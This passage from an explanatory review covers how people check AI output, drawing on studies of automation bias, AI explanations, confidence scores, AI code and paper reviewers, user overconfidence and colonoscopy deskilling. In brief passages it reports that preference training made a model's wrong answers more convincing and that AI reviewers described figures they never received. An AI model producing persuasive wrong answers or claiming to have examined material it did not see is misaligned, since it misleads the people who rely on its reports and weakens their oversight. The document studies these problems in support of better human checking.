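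This bias was easier to detect than the ones in hiring and writing, because every biased label contradicted the image beside it. People working alone classified more than 90% of these images correctly. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI made an average of 2.2 errors on the ten critical images, compared with 0.7 among those without it.

The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase to test what happened when people lost the AI's help or got it only later. The table shows how often people misclassified the critical images.

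| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its particular error after they no longer had its help. They made hardly any errors on other types of image, so they had not simply become careless. The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and which the AI had never labelled. In the third experiment, people who had just used the AI classified 3.7 of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among people who had not yet used it.

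Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either needed time to start examining the images properly again or had learnt a new rule from the AI. The second explanation fits the balanced images better, since looking harder at them would not reveal an answer. Learning from an AI that is usually right can be reasonable, and the participants had no feedback on where it was wrong.

The paper describes the effect as long-term, but the second phase took place in the same session as the first, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. The participants were students and online volunteers who had only brief practice at an artificial task. Clinicians would have more knowledge of their own, but they would usually have a less obvious rule to check the AI against.

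Many participants noticed that the AI made errors. In the second experiment, 58% of those who had used it said so, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. Errors may have been easier to notice in the third experiment because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images instead of a sixth, and because half of the participants had first done the task alone and could compare. Yet people followed the wrong labels about as often in both experiments. Participants were asked whether they had detected any errors, and someone can catch a few wrong labels without realising that they all involve the same type of image.

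The participants classified nearly two-thirds of the critical images correctly even when the AI gave them the wrong answer. But resisting most individual suggestions may not be enough to keep a bias out. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time, but the researchers report that interacting with it still increased their bias.

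Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who worked alone first still made more errors on the critical images once the AI was introduced, rising from 7% to 37%, although the researchers had expected working alone first to protect them. But these participants had practised on different images, whereas Naaman writes about the same question he later takes to the AI. His notes at least give him something to compare with the final text, which participants in the writing experiments lacked.

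## Explanations, confidence scores and AI reviewers as aids to checking

AI tools can also help users check AI output. An AI can explain its answer or show how confident it is, and a second AI can list faults in the first one's work. Confidence scores might help users decide which outputs to check, lists of faults might show them where to look, and explanations might help them recognise an error once they are looking at it.

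Suppose a shop takes 20% off a jacket and then another 10% off the reduced price, and an AI says that the total discount is 30%. It could explain this in two ways:

- "Retailers add successive discounts on the same item together, so the total discount is 30%."
- "A £100 jacket costs £80 after the first discount. Ten per cent of £80 is £10, so the final price is £70, a total discount of 30%."

A reader of the second explanation can see within seconds that 10% of £80 is £8, which makes the total discount 28%. The first gives her only a general claim to believe or doubt. Under the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile when p × q × L > c. The second explanation lowers c, the effort of a check, and raises q, the chance that the check finds the error. The first changes neither, but she may conclude from it that p, the chance of an error, is low.

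### Explanations that persuade and explanations that people can check

In early experiments, explanations mostly made AI advice more persuasive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

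Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that language models now give. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a model's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the reasoning trace (the text the model produces while working towards an answer), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it.

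The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates, with "accept" counting as a "yes".

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
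| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace judged the same share of answers correctly (60.4%) as people who saw the two-sided explanation. Their d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, was also similar. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling the two apart. The main difference was that people who saw the trace were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Even so, the trace didn't make people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

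The two-sided explanation is still promising because people who saw it accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument afterwards to justify the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A confusing trace may be a sign that the model has made a mistake.

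An explanation may add little for people who can already judge the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students who had passed a mathematics test judged AI answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. The sample is too small to read much into the difference, but the working did not appear to help.

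Zhu and colleagues also propose a score for how well explanations expose errors. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. They therefore sort the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether the rater judges it correctly without an explanation. The score is the average accuracy across the groups once the rater has seen the explanation:

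v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_TN + v_FP + v_FN)

Among the rater's initial decisions, TP are right answers accepted, FN are right answers rejected, TN are wrong answers rejected, and FP are wrong answers accepted. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

When AI models did the rating, the most accurate systems tended to have some of the lowest scores. The raters caught 72% of one small model's wrong answers in the FP group before its developers trained it on people's preferences, and 60% afterwards. This fits the earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that training for human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. But the AI raters agreed only moderately with the students, so the scores may not hold for human raters.

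Adding information to the explanations raised the score, but rewording them did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used an outside fact-check.

A better layout may also help people, though it matters less for AI raters, which don't lose their place in the text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), a study with 125 people, participants detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary step-by-step solutions, 80.6% when the steps were interactive, and 85.6% when the solution was an interactive graph.

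Links to sources can make the evidence easier to reach. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on correct ones. The paper adds that broken links or worthless sources would presumably not help. A link to a real but irrelevant page could even do harm if the user takes it as proof without opening it.

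### Tutors who overrode correct advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written explanations with highlighting. Their 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online) judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it credited the student's effort and was specific about what went well. Each participant judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time.

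In each cell of the table, the first figure is for tutors and the second for the other participants.

| AI help | Accuracy | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
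| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
| All three | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

People with AI did better than people without it, but both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every AI verdict. Tutors rejected correct verdicts more often than other participants and ended up less accurate. The paper's subtitle calls this a "paradox of expertise". But without AI, the tutors did no better than the others, so they had little expertise on this task to justify overriding the AI. They may also have had reasonable views about praise that differed from the official answers. The two senior tutors who labelled the responses sometimes disagreed with each other.

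Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They did not help people discriminate, since d′ averaged over the two groups was about 0.4 with the verdict alone and slightly lower with reasons. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both added roughly four to six seconds to judgements that had taken six or seven. Readers could check the reasons only against their own idea of good praise, which is harder than checking arithmetic, such as whether 10% of £80 is £8.

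### Confidence scores and highlighted passages

The highlighting in the tutoring study showed which words the AI credited. Other tools highlight passages where the AI may be wrong, which requires some measure of its uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so software can highlight the words with low probabilities. It can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence. The user then sees coloured text, a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure".

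These measures can flag correct words and miss errors. When a model splits probability between "doctor" and "physician", each word gets a lower probability, though both are right. The model may also give a high probability to a common misconception. If a draft leaves out a patient's allergy, there is no passage to highlight.

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers that the system scores at 90% are right. A calibrated score can help the user decide what to check. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile if a draft had more than a 6.7% chance of containing an error, so the user should check drafts that score below about 93%. But the score does not help her recognise an error. If ten answers each score 90%, she should expect one to be wrong, but the scores do not show which. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in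 which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but, for this reason, did not make their decisions more accurate. They also cite evidence that language models often overstate their confidence. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, adding calibrated expressions of confidence to explanations did not help the AI raters catch errors.

Highlighting directs attention within a draft, so it can also draw attention away from the rest, as boxes on medical images sometimes do. Suppose a draft makes 100 statements, of which 10 are wrong, and someone who reads the whole draft would catch 5 of them. With highlighting, she checks only the highlighted statements but recognises 80% of the errors there:

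| Errors highlighted | Errors she catches | Errors left, highlighted and not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 7.2 | 1.8 and 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 5.6 | 1.4 and 3 |
| 5 of 10 | 4 | 1 and 5 |

In this example, highlighting helps only if it covers more than about six of the ten errors. She could catch more by also skimming the unhighlighted text, but the lack of highlighting gives her a reason to skip it.

### What people add to an AI reviewer's list

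An AI reviewer provides more information than a highlight because it describes the suspected error. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. To test it, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

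Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, but with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they improved the reviews mainly by removing false alarms and did little to find bugs CriticGPT had missed.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT, without its final search step, on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person who saw the criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no criticisms marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor because the 24% covers only the answers it flagged, and some raters may have deferred to it.

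*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI review changes what people find. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs with faults planted by the researchers. They wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and a third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated.

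| Starting point | Inserted faults in the final review (median) | All issues reported (average) | Different lines discussed, all reviews together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| List of all inserted faults | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews named an average of 42% of the inserted faults, so developers who started from those reviews added few more. If people working alone find half of the faults, and their misses are unrelated to the AI's, the two together should find about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). Most of the extra issues in these reviews were minor. Developers kept an average of 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 points, and neither kind of list saved them time.

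Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the places the AI named. This is supported by the wider range of lines that developers commented on when they started without a list, but comments show only where developers reported a problem, not where they looked. The missing 21 percentage points could also be explained by GPT-4 naming mostly faults that developers would have found anyway. The combined total would then stay near 50% even if everyone read the whole program carefully. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody reviewed the same program both with and without the AI's list.

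### How many inserted errors AI reviewers catch

Current models are much better reviewers than GPT-4, but their results depend heavily on the instructions they receive. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a changed decimal to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The researchers tested twelve AI reviewers, including Skepthical, which they had built. Some reviewers received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

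| Reviewer | Astrophysics: short request | Astrophysics: detailed | Machine learning: short request | Machine learning: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

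The best systems caught more than half of even the subtle errors. But a user who makes a short request may get a fluent report that misses most of the errors, with no sign that it missed them. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code wrote 21 multi-line programs to check the papers when given detailed instructions and none when given the short request, though it could have written them both times.

Misused citations were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical, which is required to open the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could fetch the papers but never did. In machine learning, the best systems caught about 60% without this step, probably because the models already knew more of the literature. To catch these errors, an AI reviewer needs either the source or enough knowledge to do without it, as a person does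 when checking a dose.

On unaltered papers, under 10% of most systems' flags were clearly wrong. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. All of these figures depend on AI models, which inserted the errors and judged whether each review had found them. A person checked the detection judgements for only one paper.

Older models did far worse in a similar test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review conference submissions containing 145 inserted errors. The models caught 12.1%, or 22.2% when they were told to cross-check numbers and figures. Both gave average scores of about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received, so a detailed comment is weak evidence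 that a reviewer examined what the comment describes.

### When the request is too narrow

An AI reviewer may also leave out problems that it would report under a different instruction. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology scenarios in text, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. None mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

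Shin compares this with inattentional blindness. The last result doesn't need that explanation, because the models were following instructions. The middle result is more worrying, because a model asked for details about a nodule is still free to mention a collapsed lung. Even so, it shows only that the models didn't report the second finding, not that they failed to detect it. Someone who asks an AI to check the references in a clinical letter shouldn't assume a dosage is correct because the AI didn't mention it.

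The scenarios came from templates, most of the models were older, and one leading model in the wider study was largely unaffected. In a test of only 24 scenarios, a separate AI given an open-ended request identified every omitted finding.

This result is compatible with the benefit that Zubeldia's team found from detailed instructions, because those instructions covered many kinds of error, while Shin's named a single target. Even so, the detailed instructions roughly halved the number of general problems that reviewers raised on unaltered papers, and reviewers were rarely wrong about those problems. They caught no fewer of the inserted general errors, though, so it is unclear how much the instructions weakened the reviews, if at all. Running one review with a detailed checklist and another with an open request would cover both possibilities, but it would give the user more comments to check.

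### When people and AI reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a person alone would catch 50 of 100 errors and an AI reviewer 60:

| How they work together | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Both search everything, and their misses are unrelated | 80 |
| Both search everything, but the person finds only errors the AI also finds | 60 |
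| The person only reads the AI's list, and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real errors on it | 54 |

In the last row, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone. Including the person may still be worthwhile if she removes many false alarms, as the contractors working with CriticGPT did.

People and AI often find the same cases hard. In the tutoring study, people without AI were wrong on about 53% of the responses that the AI got wrong, but on only 24% of those it got right. Both were wrong on about 10.5% of all responses, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Assuming unrelated mistakes would make human review look safer than it is, in this case by underestimating shared errors by almost half.

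A human and an AI reviewer are more likely to miss different errors when they have different knowledge or evidence. The contractors in OpenAI's study sometimes did not know the software library in question, which a model might know well. A scientist who has read a cited paper can catch a misquotation that an AI reviewer without the paper would accept. But if an AI-written note omits a patient's allergy, neither a colleague who never met the patient nor an AI reviewer that sees only the note can tell. An AI reviewer that also has the recording of the consultation might catch the omission.

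## Users' confidence and unaided skill after working with AI

People usually learn that they missed an error only if somebody else finds it. Topaz discovered that his reference was fake because an editor queried it. Suppose someone reviews 100 AI drafts, 10 of which contain an error, and catches 4 of the errors. As far as she can tell, the AI is 96% accurate and she has caught every error, but it is actually 90% accurate and she has missed six.

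Fluent AI answers may also raise users' confidence without any gain in accuracy. People often slow down and check when a task feels difficult, and answers that come instantly and read well remove some of that difficulty, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026).

### How well people judge their results with AI

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) used 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test to study how well people judge their own work with AI. In their first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on every problem. They solved an average of 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5.

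The first study had no comparison group of its own, so the researchers ran a second with 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked alone. They also promised a bonus to people who estimated their score accurately, in case participants in the first study had not tried to.

In a follow-up study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten problems with AI help. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

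| Experiment | AI help | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, second study | None | 48.6% | 68.1% | 20 |
| 2024, second study | ChatGPT | 66.6% | 85.7% | 19 |
| 2026 | Answer only | 61.8% | 79.2% | 17 |
| 2026 | Answer and summary | 61.1% | 80.7% | 20 |
| 2026 | Full reasoning, then answer | 54.6% | 79.1% | 24 |

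In the 2024 study, ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so people with AI overestimated their scores no more than people without it. The title of Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, overstates what this comparison shows.

In the 2026 experiment, people who saw the full reasoning solved fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, but thought they had done just as well. The reasoning may not be the only cause, because it came from a different, smaller model. However, the researchers chose problems on which both models scored 5 out of 10.

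For catching errors, the average estimate matters less than whether people feel unsure about the particular answers that are wrong. In the second 2024 study, people rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct answers | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one | 61% | 62% |

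People with AI were more confident in their wrong answers than people without AI were in their correct ones. The two groups were equally good at telling their own correct answers from their wrong ones, and both did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. So someone who rechecks only the answers she feels less than 80% sure about would probably recheck fewer of her wrong answers when she uses AI. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may have got different problems wrong.

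People using ChatGPT also did no better than ChatGPT alone, which solved an average of 13.65 problems over 100 runs, slightly more than their 13.31. In the 2026 experiment, people beat the AI, which was wrong on half of the problems, so they must have corrected some of its errors. But those who saw only its answers thought they had got about two problems wrong, when the actual number was almost four.

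### Whether low and high scorers misjudge themselves equally

Without AI, people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their scores more than people who do well. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears when people use AI, and Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

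The raw scores do not show this. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the second study, the lowest scorers also overestimated significantly more, although the difference was about half as large with AI as without it (0.73 versus 1.42 standard deviations).

Raw scores can mislead here, because some people land in the lowest group through bad luck and had no reason to expect a low score. The researchers therefore relied on a statistical model. If a person's ability is θ, and Φ is the normal-curve conversion used earlier for the prevalence effect, the model predicts these shares of problems:

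Solved = Φ(θ)

Estimated = Φ[(θ + b) / σ]

The bias, b, is how much people overestimate themselves in general, and σ measures how weakly their estimates follow their ability. If σ is 1, everyone overestimates by the same amount on the scale of θ. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it (95% interval 0.93 to 1.36), so the researchers conclude that the effect had disappeared.

However, how much the same shift in θ changes an estimated score depends on how many problems someone solves. With the study's values for AI users (b = 0.63 and σ = 1.13), someone who solves 50% of the problems thinks she has solved 71%, an overestimate of 21 percentage points. Someone who solves 80% thinks she has solved 90%, an overestimate of 10 points. Without AI, the overestimates would be 19 and 5 points. In this range, which covers most of the scores with AI, weaker performers still overestimate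 more under the study's model.

In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated themselves slightly more. The correlation was only about 0.2, so self-rated understanding explains roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation.

### Overconfidence does not always appear

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found, by contrast, that participants in a 704-person experiment underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by an average of 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI alone. The conditions did not differ significantly. Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves may depend more on the task than on the AI.

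Overconfident people do not necessarily accept more AI errors. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a logic experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. It therefore matters what people are overconfident about, since they may reject good advice if they overrate their own reasoning but see no reason to check an answer they reached with the AI if they overrate that answer.

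### Unaided colonoscopies after AI arrives

The experiments on confidence measured people while they had access to AI or shortly afterwards. A separate concern is deskilling, in which people who work with an aid become worse at the job without it. If they do, they may also become worse at catching what the aid misses.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to draw boxes around suspected polyps. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using AI on other patients.

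*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before working with AI and 22.4% after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, the season and the mix of patients as possible causes. Adjusting for age and sex only partly accounts for differences in the mix of patients. Workload is another possible cause, since doctors with more patients or a new system to manage may inspect each bowel less carefully. A later commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026),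 advises caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

### What happens when the AI is removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

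| Study and doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other patients) |
| Pedersen, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal of AI) |
| Pedersen, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal of AI) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain in unaided detection after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were also different, with fewer having inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment, the doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), which shows how much patient mix can distort a before-and-after comparison.

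For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore gives some evidence against a lasting loss as large as the one in Poland, but it could have missed a smaller one. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often at the end than at the start, and the other three found them less often. Some inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and one did only 14.

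Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss is temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. But the studies also differed in their doctors, patients and measures of detection. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test all of them without AI, immediately and again later.

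Even a real loss of unaided skill could be worth accepting if doctors rarely work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If unaided detection falls by 6 points and AI adds 9, a hospital still finds more patients with adenomas as long as it uses AI in more than 6 / (6 + 9), or 40%, of its procedures. If AI adds 14 points, the threshold is 30%. But the experienced doctors in Norway did not gain from AI, so for them any loss of unaided skill would be a net loss.

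### Lost skill, changed habits and lower effort

The term "deskilling" suggests that doctors have forgotten how to find adenomas, but a lower detection rate has other possible causes. A doctor may still recognise adenomas perfectly well and look in fewer places, or know where to look and take less trouble over it. Separate measurements could tell these apart:

| Explanation | What has changed | What to measure |
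|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The doctor recognises fewer adenomas, even when they are in plain view | Accuracy on recorded clips that show the adenoma clearly, with ample time and a reward for correct answers |
| Changed search habits | The doctor looks at less of the bowel wall or waits for a box to appear | Eye movements and the area the camera covers in unaided procedures |
| Lower effort | The doctor could search as well as before but does not | Inspection time, and whether detection recovers immediately when the doctor knows that a colleague will review the recording |

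Researchers would need to take these measurements before and after doctors use AI, and compare the results with those of doctors who never use it. A doctor who scores as well as before on the clips but finds fewer adenomas in patients probably has not lost the ability to recognise them. Eye tracking could then show whether her search has changed. It is harder to tell whether her habits have changed or she is making less effort, because people who make less effort also tend to look at less. If she returns to her old search pattern as soon as she is asked to search carefully, reduced effort is the more likely cause.

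The evidence on this is incomplete. In the experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled less when AI boxes were in use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this could explain the Polish result, but Troya's team did not test whether the narrower search continued after the boxes were removed. In Norway, doctors spent longer inspecting the bowel with AI than without it, which is some evidence that AI did not reduce their effort in that phase. However, those times exclude many procedures in which doctors removed or sampled tissue.

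### Learning from AI

Practice with AI can also affect skills that people are still learning. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics when they had ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in later exams. These students may have failed to develop a skill rather than lost one, because ChatGPT did work they would have learnt from.

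Some doctors seem to improve instead. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that tracked unaided colonoscopies for three years after a hospital introduced AI. Detection did not decline, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster than before. Those with low rates showed no significant change. The doctors might have improved over three years anyway, so the study is weak evidence that using AI improved their skills.

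AI could plausibly teach its users, since people in Vicente and Matute's experiments kept an AI's bias after they stopped using it and could presumably pick up correct habits the same way. A doctor who searches the bowel herself and then sees the AI draw a box around a polyp she passed over learns at once what she missed, but a student who copies a finished answer has no attempt of her own to compare with it.

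## What helps users catch AI errors

Designers and employers can help users catch more errors, but most remedies improve only one of the four steps. For example, a warning may lead a doctor to check a draft without helping her recognise that a dose is wrong.

### Warnings and incentives

Warnings are easy to add, and in some experiments they work. In 2026, Vicente and Matute tested them with the same kind of task as in their earlier experiments, in which participants worked first with an AI that was always wrong about one type of image, and then without it.

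In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. In the second, half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong.

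| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | Read "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Read neither | 29% | 19% |
| Second | Warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third | Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made no detectable difference while the AI was on, and people who had read the warning still made about eight times as many errors as people working alone.

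Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people in the third experiment once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI. This is a weak argument, since the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. Pooling the second and third experiments gives a better estimate. With the AI on, warned people made errors on 24% of the critical images and unwarned people on 32%. After the AI was turned off, the figures were 14% and 26%. So the warning probably helps, but most of the errors remain while people are using the AI.

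The warnings did not noticeably make people reject correct advice. But participants could classify nearly all the images without help, so distrusting the AI did them little harm. In a harder task, a warning might lead people to reject good advice along with the bad.

Users may also know roughly how often an AI is wrong without recognizing when it is. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but they followed its wrong advice more often than either group.

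Rewards, or having to answer for the result, can also give people a reason to check. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people with incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people without them. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less automation bias in a simulated flight task when people had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

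But it matters what people are held accountable for. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A hospital that punishes missed cancers but not needless scans gives its doctors a reason to accept every finding the AI marks. Rewarding people for catching errors is also difficult because someone has to know where the errors are.

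### Labels that disclose AI use

A label saying that AI helped to write a text might prompt readers to check it, if they notice the label. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the eyes of 40 people reading news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a label. Half then read eight articles with a one-line label, and the other half read eight with a detailed label. The researchers told everyone to read the label first, but six people said they had missed or skipped it in at least one session.

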